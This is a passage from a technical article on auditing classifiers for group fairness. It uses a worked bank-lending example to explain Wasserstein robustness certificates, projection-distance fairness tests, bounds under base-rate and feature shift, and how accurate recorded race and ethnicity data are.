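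For group 1 in the bank's file, this worst case is the 500-dollar wage cut, which lowered the approval rate among repayers to 0.64. If 8 refused repayers in group 0 are within 500 dollars of approval, a 500-dollar raise would bring that group's approvals to 328 of 400 repayers, or 0.82. The worst-case gap is then 0.18 ± 0.07. The auditor can report with 95% confidence that group 0's advantage would stay below about 0.25 even if every applicant's income changed by up to 500 dollars. The interval accounts for sampling noise, which the 500-dollar limit on income changes does not cover.

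### Choosing the radius

Separating sampling error from changes in the applicant population makes the radius easier to choose, because the auditor can base it only on evidence about how applicants change. A bank with several years of records could measure the distance between successive years within each cell. Two random halves of one year's records will also be some distance apart, so the bank should compare the distance between years with that baseline. A bank without such records could start from a specific event, such as a wage cut of known size.

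Another option is to report the largest radius at which the classifier still passes. Ehyaei and colleagues give this form of the certificate in an appendix theorem, as a limit on δ for a given tolerance ε. The bank's sample has an equal opportunity gap of 0.04, and each approved repayer in group 1 who drops below the threshold adds 0.004. Two and a half such people would raise the gap to the tolerance of 0.05, since a distribution can move half of one person's weight. At 500 dollars each, the total is 1,250 dollars, so with q = 1 the classifier passes only up to a radius of 1.25 dollars per applicant, or less if anyone is closer to the threshold. A regulator can judge how likely a change of that size is without accepting the bank's choice of δ.

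If the auditor picks the radius δ by hand, as in the HELOC experiment, the certificate means that any population with the sample's proportions and within δ of the sample has a gap of at most ε. This can be exactly true, but it gives no probability that the real population meets those conditions. δ also means little without the units of distance, since 0.01 could be ten dollars of income or a hundredth of a standard deviation. The worst-case gap falls toward the sample gap as the radius shrinks, so almost any classifier with a sample gap below ε will pass at some radius. An auditor who will issue a pass or fail should therefore fix the radius and the units before computing the gap.

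## Testing whether an observed gap is more than chance

When an auditor picks the radius by hand, the certificate does not come with a probability that it holds. A hypothesis test needs no radius. It starts from the assumption that the classifier is fair, and the auditor chooses only the significance level, usually 5%, which is the probability of rejecting a fair classifier.

Taskesen et al. and Si et al. both measure how unfair a classifier looks on a sample by the projection distance, which is the smallest Wasserstein distance the sample has to move for the classifier to be fair on it. Their tests reject fairness if this distance is too large. Both tests put an infinite transport cost on changes of group or label, so only the features move.

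A certificate uses the same method as the test, but in reverse. The test finds the smallest change to the distribution that brings the gap to zero, while a certificate gives the largest gap possible when the distribution changes by at most δ. In the test on decisions, only people near the decision boundary move, and they cross it in the directions that close the gap. In a certificate's worst case, people near the boundary cross it in the directions that widen the gap.

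### The test on decisions

Si and colleagues reduce the search over all distributions to one number per person. Let d_i be the distance from person i to the nearest point where the classifier would decide differently, and let p_i be the fraction of that person's weight that crosses over. The projection distance is

the minimum of (1/N) × Σ p_i d_i, with each p_i between 0 and 1, such that the gap after the moves is zero.

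This is a linear program. For a single criterion, sorting solves it.

The bank's equal opportunity gap is 0.04. This time, we assume that each group has one repayer with an income 25 dollars above the threshold, one 75 dollars above, one 125 dollars above and so on, with the same spacing below it. Each approved repayer adds 2.5 to the total in group 0 and subtracts 4 in group 1, which gives a total of 40. Raising a refused group 1 repayer's income above the threshold lowers the total by 4, and reducing an approved group 0 repayer's income below it lowers the total by 2.5.

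The algorithm ranks people by how much moving them lowers the total per dollar. A group 1 repayer who is 75 dollars below the threshold scores 4/75 = 0.053. This person ranks ahead of a group 0 repayer who is 75 dollars above the threshold (0.033), but behind one who is only 25 dollars above it (0.1). The algorithm moves people in this order until the total reaches zero. Seven group 1 repayers move above the threshold, and four group 0 repayers, plus 0.8 of a fifth person's weight, move below it. Both approval rates are then 0.788.

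The moves add up to 1,805 dollars, so the projection distance is about 1.81 dollars per applicant. Moves totaling the same 1,805 dollars in the opposite direction would double the gap to 0.08, the worst-case gap at that radius.

To decide whether 1.81 dollars is too far, the auditor needs to know how far a fair classifier's sample would typically have to move. Si and colleagues prove that under fairness, N times the projection distance settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows. For a single criterion it is

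N × distance → (v / 2S) × χ²₁.

Here χ²₁ is the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Such a variable exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. v is N times the squared standard error of the gap. S measures how easily the gap closes, and equals the density of people at the decision boundary times their average squared weight.

For the bank, v is 1.13. With income in thousands of dollars, S is 0.02 × 4² + 0.02 × 2.5² = 0.445, so the critical value is 3.84 × 1.13 / (2 × 0.445), or about 4,900 dollars. N times the distance is only 1,805 dollars, so the test does not reject fairness. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the distance per applicant would barely change, but N times the distance would rise to about 18,000 dollars. The critical value would still be about 4,900 dollars, so the test would reject fairness.

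For one criterion and two groups, the distance the auditor uses for the features hardly affects the test result in large samples. When the gap is small, N times the projection distance is close to N × gap² / 2S, and S cancels because it also appears in the critical value. The projection test therefore rejects when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, as does the ordinary test for a difference between two proportions.

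In small samples they can differ, partly because the auditor has to estimate S. Si and colleagues estimate it by counting people near the boundary, giving more weight to those who are closer. Their simulations use a bandwidth of N^(−1/5), which is 0.25 for 1,000 applicants. That means 250 dollars if the file records income in thousands, but 25 cents if it records income in dollars. They report that the constant made little difference in their simulations, but a bank should still choose its units carefully. The theory also requires people to be spread smoothly around the boundary, so at least one continuous feature must influence the decision.

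### Why only a few people move

Gaps due to chance typically shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of people in the sample. Closing such a gap means moving a number of people proportional to N × 1/√N = √N across the boundary. Since people are spread smoothly around the boundary, the nearest √N of them lie within a distance of about 1/√N. The total distance moved therefore stays roughly constant as N grows, and the average over all N people shrinks as 1/N. If the bank quadruples its sample, a typical chance gap halves, twice as many people have to cross, and each moves half as far.

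This pattern occurs because the decision jumps at the threshold. When the quantity under test varies smoothly with the features, as a score does, the smallest correction instead moves nearly everyone by about 1/√N.

### The test on average scores

Taskesen and colleagues avoid the jump by testing scores. Their test covers logistic classifiers, where the score is s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·x)) and β holds the coefficients. It asks whether repayers in the two groups have the same average score, a criterion known as probabilistic equal opportunity. The statistic is N × R, where R is the squared projection distance with q = 2:

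R = the maximum over γ of (1/N) × Σ over repayers of the minimum over x of { ‖x − x_i‖² + γ λ_i s(x) }.

The weight λ_i is 4 for the bank's repayers in group 1 and −2.5 for those in group 0. The number γ sets the penalty on unfairness. For a given γ, each repayer's record moves to the point that minimizes the sum of the penalty for moving and the penalty on its score. The outer maximum is reached at the γ for which the average scores match.

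With ordinary Euclidean distance, every record moves along the direction of β, so the inner problem is only to find how far each record moves. This problem is still non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a distance that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The score curve is S-shaped, so a record on its flat part may gain a lot from a long move even when a short one gains nothing. Taskesen and colleagues therefore check a fine grid of distances for each record. The search for γ is well behaved and needs no grid.

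If the classifier is fair, the distribution of N × R approaches that of θ × χ²₁ in large samples. The scale θ is N times the squared standard error of the gap in average scores, divided by the average squared slope of the weighted score. As in the test on decisions, the slope term cancels in large samples, so the test becomes an ordinary comparison of two averages.

Both papers check the false alarm rate by drawing 2,000 samples from an artificial population in which the classifier is fair. At the 5% level, the test on scores rejected too rarely in small samples, with a rate of 0.7% for samples of 100 people and 4.1% for samples of 1,000. Si and colleagues report that the test on decisions rejected far too often in very small samples, with a rate of 22.6% at 30 people, 5.4% at 100 and 4.3% at 1,000.

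The failure at a sample size of 30 is unsurprising, since only a tenth of the population are positives in the smaller group, which is about three people per sample. The statistic's distribution was already close to the theoretical one at that size, so the estimated critical value is probably the cause.

### Equal scores and unequal decisions

Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates. Suppose half the repayers in group 0 score 0.65 and half score 0.75, while every repayer in group 1 scores 0.70. Both groups average 0.70, but if the bank approves scores of 0.70 or higher, it approves half the repayers in group 0 and all of those in group 1. Taskesen and colleagues show an example in which the two criteria mostly agree, but they warn that a classifier can satisfy one and fail the other.

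Two fairness tests responded differently to regularisation, which penalises large coefficients during training. Taskesen and colleagues trained logistic classifiers with increasing penalties on COMPAS, a dataset on US criminal defendants. Their test rejected fairness over a wide range of penalties and stopped rejecting it only when the penalty was large, by which point accuracy had fallen. Si and colleagues applied their test on decisions to regularised logistic classifiers trained on the same data. The statistic fell only slightly, and the test kept rejecting fairness even under strong penalties.

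Si and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. Suppose 70% of the positives in group 0 and 50% in group 1 score 0.88, the rest score 0.12, and the threshold is 0.5. The gap in average scores is 0.15. Dividing every coefficient by 20 changes the scores to 0.525 and 0.475 and shrinks the gap to 0.01. The approval rates are still 70% and 50%, because no score has crossed 0.5.

This explains why the gap in scores shrinks, but it can't fully explain the test result. Dividing the coefficients by 20 shrinks the chance variation in the scores by the same factor as the gap, so the gap is just as significant as before. It also makes the scores less responsive to the features, so records have to move about as far as before to equalise them. Something else must have contributed on COMPAS. Most likely the penalty shrank some coefficients more than others, which brought the groups' average scores closer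 together without equalising their decisions. Shrinkage alone can still mislead an auditor who compares the gap in scores with a fixed tolerance instead of testing its significance, because it can bring the gap under any tolerance.

### Failing to reject does not show fairness

The bank's equal opportunity gap passed the test, but many unfair classifiers would pass with a sample of this size. If the population's gap is 0.04, the test rejects the hypothesis of no gap only about 22% of the time with 1,000 applicants, compared with about 96% with 10,000. Errors in the recorded groups usually make rejection even less likely.

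*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses the term "no-power zone" for when a group is too small for a test to reject fairness. It recommends calculating the smallest gap a test could detect for each group size. In the bank's sample, any equal opportunity gap below 0.066 passes at the 5% level. Reporting that number next to a pass would keep readers from taking the pass as evidence that there is no gap.

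With a large enough sample, a gap too small to matter can also be statistically significant. Si and colleagues therefore extend their test to allow a tolerance ε. The extended test assumes that group 0's advantage is at most ε, and the projection distance is the least movement needed to bring the gap down to ε. If the sample gap is already below ε, the distance is zero and the test can't reject the assumption. To limit group 1's advantage as well, the auditor repeats the test with the groups swapped.

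The critical value is conservative. The false alarm rate is 5% when the population's gap equals ε. If the gap is smaller, the rate is lower and falls towards zero as the sample grows. With several criteria, the critical value is set for the case where every gap equals its tolerance, so it is stricter than necessary when only one does.

In large samples, the test for a single criterion amounts to rejecting when the gap exceeds the tolerance ε by more than 1.645 standard errors. With ε = 0.02, the bank's gap exceeds ε by only 0.6 standard errors. With 10,000 applicants, the same gap would exceed ε by 1.9 standard errors, which is enough to conclude that the gap is above 0.02.

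The tolerance test still starts by assuming that the gap is within the tolerance. An auditor who wants evidence of fairness has to start from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least ε, and test whether the data are inconsistent with it. The standard method, called equivalence testing, checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −ε and ε. For the bank, that interval runs from −0.015 to 0.095, so the sample supports a claim that the gap is below 0.10 but not that it is below 0.05. Taskesen and colleagues similarly warn against using their own test's results as "an absolute certification".

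### Results on real data

Si and colleagues tried their test on three datasets. Arrhythmia covers 452 heart patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their version of COMPAS covers 5,278 defendants, and they compared two racial groups. Drug holds survey answers on drug use from 1,885 people, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. They split each dataset at random 1,000 times, trained on 70% of the data and ran the test on the other 30% at the 5% significance level. They compared a plain support vector machine (SVM) with a model trained under a fairness constraint by a method Donini and colleagues published in 2018.

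The table shows how often each test rejected fairness. Welch's t-test divides the difference between two groups' averages by its standard error, without assuming that the groups have equal variance.

| Test and criterion | Model | Arrhythmia | COMPAS | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, equal opportunity | Plain SVM | 68.4% | 100% | 30.1% |
| | Fairness-trained | 11.6% | 16.6% | 21.6% |
| Projection, equalised odds | Plain SVM | 75.1% | 100% | 30.5% |
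| | Fairness-trained | 13.7% | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Welch, equal opportunity | Plain SVM | 76.1% | 100% | 35.5% |
| | Fairness-trained | 14.0% | 16.1% | 23.0% |

The fairness-trained model fails much less often than the other model on every dataset except Drug, where the improvement is modest. Rejection rates are harder to compare between datasets, because a low rate can come from a small gap or from a small sample. A COMPAS test set has about 1,580 people, while an Arrhythmia test set has about 136.

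Even the fairness-trained models fail the test more often than the 5% expected of a fair classifier, so the training probably reduced their gaps without removing them. But the percentages cover many retrained classifiers, so they are weak evidence about any single deployed classifier.

The two tests of equal opportunity nearly agree on COMPAS, the largest dataset, and differ most on Arrhythmia, the smallest, as expected of tests that coincide in large samples. Welch's test rejects more often in four of the six comparisons. The true gaps are unknown, so it is unclear whether those extra rejections are correct.

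### Extensions since 2025

*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) extends the test on scores to models that predict a number, such as a price or a grade, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. It tests whether two groups have the same average prediction or the same average error. The test again doesn't allow a person's group to change, but it allows the true outcome to change, which adds a finite amount to the Wasserstein distance.

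For a linear model with coefficients ρ, the squared projection distance for equal average predictions has a closed form, which simplifies to

p₀ × p₁ × (difference in average predictions)² / ‖ρ‖²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the sample. Suppose the bank sets credit limits that rise by 50 cents per dollar of income, and that two equally large groups have average limits 1,000 dollars apart. The formula gives a distance of 1,000 dollars. Everyone in the favoured group loses 1,000 dollars of income and everyone in the other group gains 1,000, which moves each average limit by 500. As with average scores, N times the squared distance approaches a scaled chi-square distribution under fairness.

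Li and colleagues compare their projection test with a permutation test, which shuffles the recorded groups at random many times and counts how often the shuffled data have a difference at least as large as the observed one. The simulations used 40 to 160 people and 100 repetitions per setting. The permutation test detected real differences slightly more often in small samples, but the two tests detected them about equally often above about 130 people. The projection test gave fewer false alarms, which Li and colleagues present as its advantage. It was also about 13.5 times faster, taking 2.7 seconds per experiment compared with 35.9.

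The lower false alarm rate is less of an advantage than it sounds, because a test at the 5% level is supposed to reject 5% of fair models. A test that rejects fewer is stricter than the auditor asked for and usually misses more real differences, which fits the small-sample results.

An error in the paper's simplified critical value for linear models may explain both the missing false alarms and the lower power, if the simulations used that version. The simplified formula uses the average squared prediction where the general theorem calls for the variance, which inflates the critical value by a factor of 1 + mean²/variance. In the example that Li and colleagues use to check the formula, the predictions have mean 1 and variance 9, so the excess is only 11%. For predicted grades with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the critical value would be 37 times what it should be. Both running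 times are long for comparing two averages among at most 160 people, so their ratio may depend on how Li and colleagues programmed each test.

Their study of Portuguese secondary school students shows that statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a gap. A linear regression predicted Portuguese grades 0.38 points higher for girls than for boys on a scale of 0 to 20, with a p-value of 0.02. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme.) Lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients, predicted grades only 0.07 points higher for boys, with a p-value of 0.01. Its predictions probably varied so little that even this small difference was statistically significant.

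Li and colleagues also use the nearest fair data to examine which features drive a gap in predicted Boston house prices between areas with high and low pollution. Their ranking of features should be read with caution. In a linear model, the smallest correction shifts each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so the feature's contribution is proportional to the coefficient squared. The ranking therefore depends on the model and the units, not on how much the two kinds of area differ in each feature.

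Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, use a single test for whether decisions are approximately fair at every possible threshold and their average benefit stays above a chosen minimum. If the test rejects, the auditor still has to find out which requirement failed.

Their fairness measure also differs from the group gap. It compares how the decision rule would treat the whole population if everyone belonged to group 1 with how it would treat them if everyone belonged to group 0. The bank's classifier ignores the group, so it would treat both cases identically and always meet this requirement, despite its demographic parity gap of 0.20.

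### When a simpler test is enough

To test one fairness criterion across two groups, an auditor can use Welch's test or the two-proportion test. Si and colleagues acknowledge that this case only requires comparing two averages, and that in large samples the simpler tests give the same result as the projection test. The simpler tests need only the decisions, groups and labels, while the projection test also needs each person's distance from the decision boundary, which a firm may not disclose.

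When one group has only a few dozen people, a permutation test is safer than any large-sample formula. If two groups have equal approval rates, their yes-or-no decisions follow the same distribution, so shuffling the group labels keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level even in tiny samples. The test's power depends on the implementation. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a method that searches for subgroups on which a model performs differently, a permutation test kept its false alarm rate near 5% but detected almost nothing at moderate effect sizes. A fluctuation test, which looks for systematic shifts in a model's errors along an attribute, did much better on the same data. The low power is probably not a general weakness of permutation tests, because a permutation test of a simple difference in averages has about the same power as Welch's test in large samples.

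Both 2021 papers argue that projection is most useful for criteria with several parts, such as equalised odds, to which Welch's test does not directly apply. The projection distance for equalised odds adds a term for people with positive labels to a term for people with negative labels, so the test gives a single result.

An auditor can also test both gaps with a simpler method. True and false positive rates involve different people, so the auditor can divide each gap by its standard error, square the results, add them and compare the total with 5.99, the 5% critical value for two gaps. The bank's total is 1.4 + 0 = 1.4, well below 5.99. This sum gives more weight to the gap measured more precisely, while the projection test on decisions gives more weight to the gap that is harder to close because fewer people are near the boundary. The auditor's choice of distance can therefore change the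 projection test's verdict.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates a system that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The company compares error rates between groups with the simple two-proportion test, but only as a first screen, because a significant difference may be too small to matter and a real difference may not reach significance in a small group. The projection test on decisions has both of these limits too. Its main addition is a list of the people whose decisions would have to change to close the gap with the least total change, which gives an auditor specific cases near the threshold to examine.

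## Which population changes the trusted bound covers

Even if every group and label recorded in the bank's file is correct, full trust excludes any population whose group-by-label proportions differ from the file's. How much this exclusion limits the audit depends on the fairness criterion.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

The equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps do not depend on the sizes of the group-and-label cells. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves this for any classifier that applies a threshold to a score, even if base rates change by different amounts in different groups.

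If features change too, the auditor can again reweight the new population to the file's proportions and measure how far the features have moved within each cell. For equal opportunity, only repayers count. With q = 1, the certificate covers the new population if

0.40 × (distance moved by group 0's repayers) + 0.25 × (distance moved by group 1's repayers) ≤ δ,

no matter how the defaulters' features have changed.

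The weights 0.40 and 0.25 come from this year's file. If a group shrinks next year, an auditor who treats the radius as an average over next year's applicants could therefore get too small a bound. The wage cut averaged 60 dollars among group 1's repayers, but if they made up only a twentieth of the file, the same radius of 15 dollars per applicant would allow an average cut of 300 dollars among them. Setting a separate limit for each cell avoids this problem.

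Ehyaei and colleagues warn that certification becomes much harder when the minority is small. They base this on a simplified condition for infinite q that divides by the smaller group's share. Their exact formula for infinite q contains no group shares, so the difficulty there comes from the simplification. With finite q, a small minority does make certification harder, because moving everyone in a small group uses up little of the radius.

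The invariance result also assumes that the features within each cell stay the same when base rates change. Asiaee and Aryan consider this most plausible when the baseline risk changes but the relationship between features and outcomes does not. A recession may change that relationship too, since it tends to turn the weakest repayers into defaulters. Suppose 50 of the 60 group 1 repayers whom the bank refused would now default, while every applicant's features and all the bank's decisions stay the same. The bank then approves 190 of the remaining 200 repayers, or 95%, and the equal opportunity gap goes from 0.04 in group 0's favour to 0.15 in group 1's favour.

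In the trusted ball, this counts as a movement of features, because repayers in group 1 now have higher incomes on average. Suppose the approved repayers earn 10,000 dollars more on average than the refused ones, and the 10 refused applicants who would still repay are typical of the original 60. The distance is then 0.25 × 0.19 × 10,000 = 475 dollars per applicant, more than 30 times the distance for the wage cut.

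### Demographic parity

A change in group shares alone does not affect the demographic parity gap either, but it does affect the overall approval rate. For the bank, that rate is 0.68 − 0.20 × (group 1's share), where 0.20 is the demographic parity gap. The rate falls from 58% to 56% if group 1 grows from 50% to 60% of applicants. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this relationship to define a classifier as fair if its overall approval rate does not depend on the mix of groups.

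They argue that changes in group shares are the main source of bias in deployment, and that their method, unlike distributionally robust optimisation, gives non-vacuous guarantees. But a guarantee over different group shares adds little for an auditor who measures the gap, because the gap is the same whatever the shares are. The harder cases are changes in features or base rates within a group.

A group's approval rate is

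base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

Suppose a classifier approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, and half of each group would repay. Both groups then have an approval rate of 0.50. If the share of repayers in group 1 falls to 0.30, its approval rate becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the gap between the groups' approval rates rises from 0 to 0.12.

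The new population is infinitely far from the old one because the labels are trusted. The bound can still cover it, because demographic parity ignores labels. In the new population, 20% of group 1 have the features of defaulters instead of repayers. If we change those people's features but keep their old labels, the resulting population has the original proportions and the same gap as the new population, 0.12, and it can be in the ball.

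Let D be the Wasserstein distance between the features of repayers and defaulters in group 1. When q = 1 and group 1 makes up half the population, the change in features requires a radius of 0.5 × 0.2 × D = 0.1 × D. Any ball with at least that radius covers the fall in the base rate.

Such a ball can be very large. Suppose income is the only feature, each group's incomes are spread evenly over a range of 25,000 dollars, and the threshold is in the middle. If repayers and defaulters are spread evenly within each half of the range, D is 7,500 dollars and the radius has to be 750 dollars per applicant. In the worst case for that radius, everyone in group 1 who is less than about 6,100 dollars above the threshold drops below it, and everyone in group 0 who is less than about 6,100 dollars below the threshold rises above it. The gap is then 0.49, four times the gap that the fall in the base rate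 produces.

In this example, the worst-case gap already reaches 0.12 at a radius of 45 dollars. But the ball of that radius does not contain the new population, and the bound is large enough only because many people are close to the threshold.

An auditor who is mainly worried about base rates can bound their effect directly. Chen and colleagues prove that if cell features stay the same and each group's base rate changes by at most B, the demographic parity gap rises by at most

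the sum over the two groups of B × |true positive rate − false positive rate|.

In the example this gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is exact. For the bank, if each group's base rate changes by up to five percentage points, the bound is 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.258. This is the worst case, in which the base rates move in the directions that widen the gap most. If a recession lowered both rates by five points, the gap would stay at about 0.20.

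Chen and colleagues also bound the effect of changes in features. For each kind of applicant, they divide how common it is after the change by how common it was before, and the bound grows with the variance of this ratio. If half of group 1 became 20% more common and the other half 20% less common, the bank's gap could rise by at most 0.10.

The tests of both bounds used 1,599,229 US census records from 2014 to 2018, with women and men as the groups and classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Within states over time, the label had a shift score of 0.1, while every feature scored below 0.01. The base-rate bound overestimated the real change in the gap from 2014 to 2018 but had the same order of magnitude. Between states, features changed more than labels, and the bound for features was useful only for some decision thresholds. The census data probably do not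 show a pure change in base rates, since people whose pay has just passed $50,000 may resemble those just below it more than those far above it.

Asiaee and Aryan show that exact demographic parity rarely holds after base rates change. If a classifier is better than random in both groups, parity can hold before and after the change only if both approval rates change by the same amount. Changing both base rates by the same proportion can change the gap, contrary to their remark that it stays the same. For example, halving both of the bank's base rates would reduce its gap from 0.20 to 0.10.

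The auditor needs no bound for people who have already applied. Demographic parity depends only on decisions and group membership, so the auditor can recount the approvals by group without waiting to see who repays.

### Criteria that condition on the decision

Predictive parity holds when approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay. In the bank's file, 320 of the 340 approved applicants in group 0 would repay, compared with 190 of 240 in group 1. The rates are 0.94 and 0.79, a gap of 0.15.

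The trusted bound does not apply to the predictive parity gap. Ehyaei and colleagues' formula compares sets of people defined by group and label, whose shares are constant throughout the ball. Predictive parity compares the approved people in each group, and their number changes when features change. The wage cut, for example, reduces the number of approved applicants in group 1 from 240 to 210. The gap is therefore no longer linear in the distribution.

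An auditor could handle this by fixing the number of approvals in each group, solving the linear problem, and repeating for other numbers. But the result would still not cover changes in base rates. Reweighting the cells does not help, because it changes the predictive parity gap. The auditor also cannot drop the labels, because the gap depends on them.

A change in base rates can have a large effect on predictive parity. In the example with approval rates of 0.8 and 0.2, 80% of approved applicants in each group would initially repay. After group 1's base rate falls to 0.30, that share drops to 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% in group 1. The predictive parity gap rises from 0 to 0.17, compared with a demographic parity gap of 0.12.

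The auditor can estimate this gap before any new loans come due. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, if cell features stay the same, old labelled data and new unlabelled data are enough to recover the new error rates and fairness gaps. In the example, group 1's new approval rate of 0.38 implies a base rate of (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.30, which gives the 0.63.

### Other ways to limit the change

In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) let the proportions of the cells change and measure the change by the Hellinger distance, which compares how much probability two distributions give to the same records. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) train classifiers to stay fair when the people in the training data receive different weights.

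| Method | What may change | What is bounded | Assumption about the sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Wasserstein ball | Features within each cell | Group gap | Records correct, proportions fixed |
| Chen and colleagues | Base rates or features within each group | Group gap | Records correct, group shares free |
| Kang and colleagues | Cell proportions, and optionally features | Prediction error where base rates are equal | Records correct, group shares free |
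| Mandal and colleagues | Weights of observed people | Group gap | Records correct, group shares fixed in the experiments |

If only the cell proportions change, the squared Hellinger distance is

1 − the sum over cells of √(old share × new share).

The fall in group 1's base rate from 0.5 to 0.3 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.10, however much the incomes of repayers and defaulters differ. The wage cut gives 0.17 if nobody else in the file has the 30 applicants' new incomes. The wage cut is the larger change by Hellinger distance but far smaller by Wasserstein distance, at 15 dollars per applicant compared with 750 for the fall in the base rate.

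Kang and colleagues bound the classifier's average error on any population that is close to the original and has equal base rates in all groups. They choose such populations because a perfect classifier could satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds there. For a small neural network trained on Adult, the census income dataset, the certified error is 18.2% at a Hellinger distance of 0.1 and 39.7% at 0.5 if only the proportions of the cells may change. A hypothetical classifier with the same error rate in every cell would have a certified error of 14.8% at every distance, because changing those proportions cannot change its average error.

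If the features may change too, the network's certified error rises to 27.4% and 82.8%, almost the same as the hypothetical classifier's 26.6% and 82.4%. The certificate is then little help in judging fairness, because it barely distinguishes a classifier with even error rates from one with uneven rates.

A low average error does not guarantee a small group gap either. If group 1 is a tenth of the population and the classifier gets every decision about its members wrong and every other decision right, the average error is only 10%, but the equal opportunity gap is 1. Kang and colleagues show that their approach can bound the gaps, but this requires an error limit in every cell.

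Sometimes no certificate exists because no population with equal base rates is close enough. The bank's base rates are 0.8 and 0.5, and the nearest such population is about 0.11 away in Hellinger distance, so the bank could not get a certificate at a distance of 0.1. This failure depends only on the base rates, so it would happen even with a perfect classifier. Kang and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as a sign that a model trained on such data is generally not very fair.

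Mandal and colleagues' theory allows any weights, which is too strict for an audit of yes-or-no decisions. An auditor could put all of group 0's weight on one approved person and all of group 1's on one refused person, which would produce a gap of 1. In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues limit how far each weight may move from 1/N and keep group shares fixed. If each weight can change by up to 10%, the bank's demographic parity gap can rise from 0.20 to 0.28. Covering the fall in group 1's base rate from 0.5 to 0.3 requires weight changes of 40%, which allow a gap of up to 0.40 in that example.

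On COMPAS, they found that a classifier trained to be fair had a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02 on the original data but at least 0.2 after reweighting, although the distribution of each feature looked almost the same. Their training method made the gap grow more slowly under reweighting on most datasets and reduced test accuracy by at most 5–10%.

Mandal and colleagues mention noisy attributes as one reason fairness results are unreliable, but reweighting does not correct anyone's recorded group. The other methods in the table also calculate their rates from the recorded groups. A bound that allows for errors in those records needs a different kind of uncertainty set, such as one based on total variation distance.

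### Unrealistic people and unrealistic populations

One objection to Wasserstein balls is that they include people who could not exist. If a bank's model uses age and years of employment, the smallest change that moves an applicant across the decision boundary may produce a 25-year-old with 20 years of work experience. If the model uses number of children, the change may produce an applicant with 1.4 children. Ehyaei and colleagues say that an ambiguity set should preserve realism, but the Wasserstein distance only keeps the new applicants close to real ones, so they can still be impossible.

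Including impossible people in the populations the bound covers can raise the worst-case gap but never lower it, so a classifier that passes with them included would also pass without them. If the classifier fails, the auditor should check which records moved and where, because the failure may depend on applicants who will never apply.

The auditor can also use the cost function to rule out impossible changes, just as full trust rules out changes of group. For example, the auditor could make the cost of changing age infinite and limit the number of children to whole numbers. These rules make the distance to the decision boundary harder to compute. As with the radius, the auditor should set them before computing the gap.

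Reweighting avoids the problem because it uses only people in the file, but for the same reason it cannot represent most wage cuts.

A population may be unrealistic even if every person in it is realistic. The gap reaches 0.49 only if people in group 1 just above the threshold lose income while people in group 0 just below it gain income, which no ordinary recession would cause. Reweighting has the same weakness, since its worst case makes approved people more common in one group and less common in the other.

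Still, there are realistic reasons for changes to be concentrated near the threshold. Chen and colleagues model applicants who know the threshold and try to reach it. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only people within a distance m below the threshold try to raise theirs, with a better chance of success the closer they are. The group's approval rate then rises by m/2. If m is 0.10 in group 0, whose members can afford more help with their applications, and 0.02 in group 1, a classifier that started with no gap ends up with one of 0.04. (Their printed bound for this model is too small because it leaves out a square root from their general theorem. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives 0.02.)

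An auditor can therefore report the worst-case gap next to the gap in a few specific scenarios. In the example with evenly spread incomes, the gap is 0.12 if group 1's base rate falls to 0.30, while the worst-case gap over the ball needed to cover that fall is 0.49.

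## Where group records come from and how accurate they are

The bounds and tests described so far assume that the group recorded in the file is correct. How safe that assumption is depends on where the record came from. The applicant may have stated their group, an agency may have copied it from an older record, a member of staff may have judged it by appearance, or software may have guessed it from a name and address.

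Most of the evidence concerns race and ethnicity, and comes from US health care and voter files. Researchers usually take people's self-reports as the standard, so an "error" here means a disagreement with self-report. This standard is a convention, since race is a social construct with no absolute standard, as Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) note in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*.

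### People's own answers

The main problem with self-report is that it is often missing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had a valid self-reported race for fewer than 39% of its 4.8 million health care users in 2004, while it was switching to new collection standards, according to *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*. The answers it did have were consistent, with only 5,203 people giving conflicting ones.

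Some people decline to answer questions about their race or ethnicity. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* (McAdam, Richard and colleagues, 2025) compared official records with a questionnaire that 6,009 service members, retirees and relatives had filled in. Among the service members and retirees, 2.7% preferred not to state their race and 5.9% their ethnicity.

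Some people give an answer that doesn't fit in the record. The military database stores only one race per person, but 7.6% of service members and retirees chose several. Of those who said they were both White and Black, the database listed 41% as Black, 32% as "other" and 15% as White. McAdam and colleagues excluded everyone who chose several races from their accuracy rates, so the rates leave out the people who are hardest to record. In a children's emergency department, the records were wrong for 56 of 206 children, including all 17 whose parents reported more than one race, according to *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*.

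### Administrative records and staff observation

An auditor needs to know what share of a group's members the records identify and what share of the people recorded as members actually belong to the group. These two shares can be very different.

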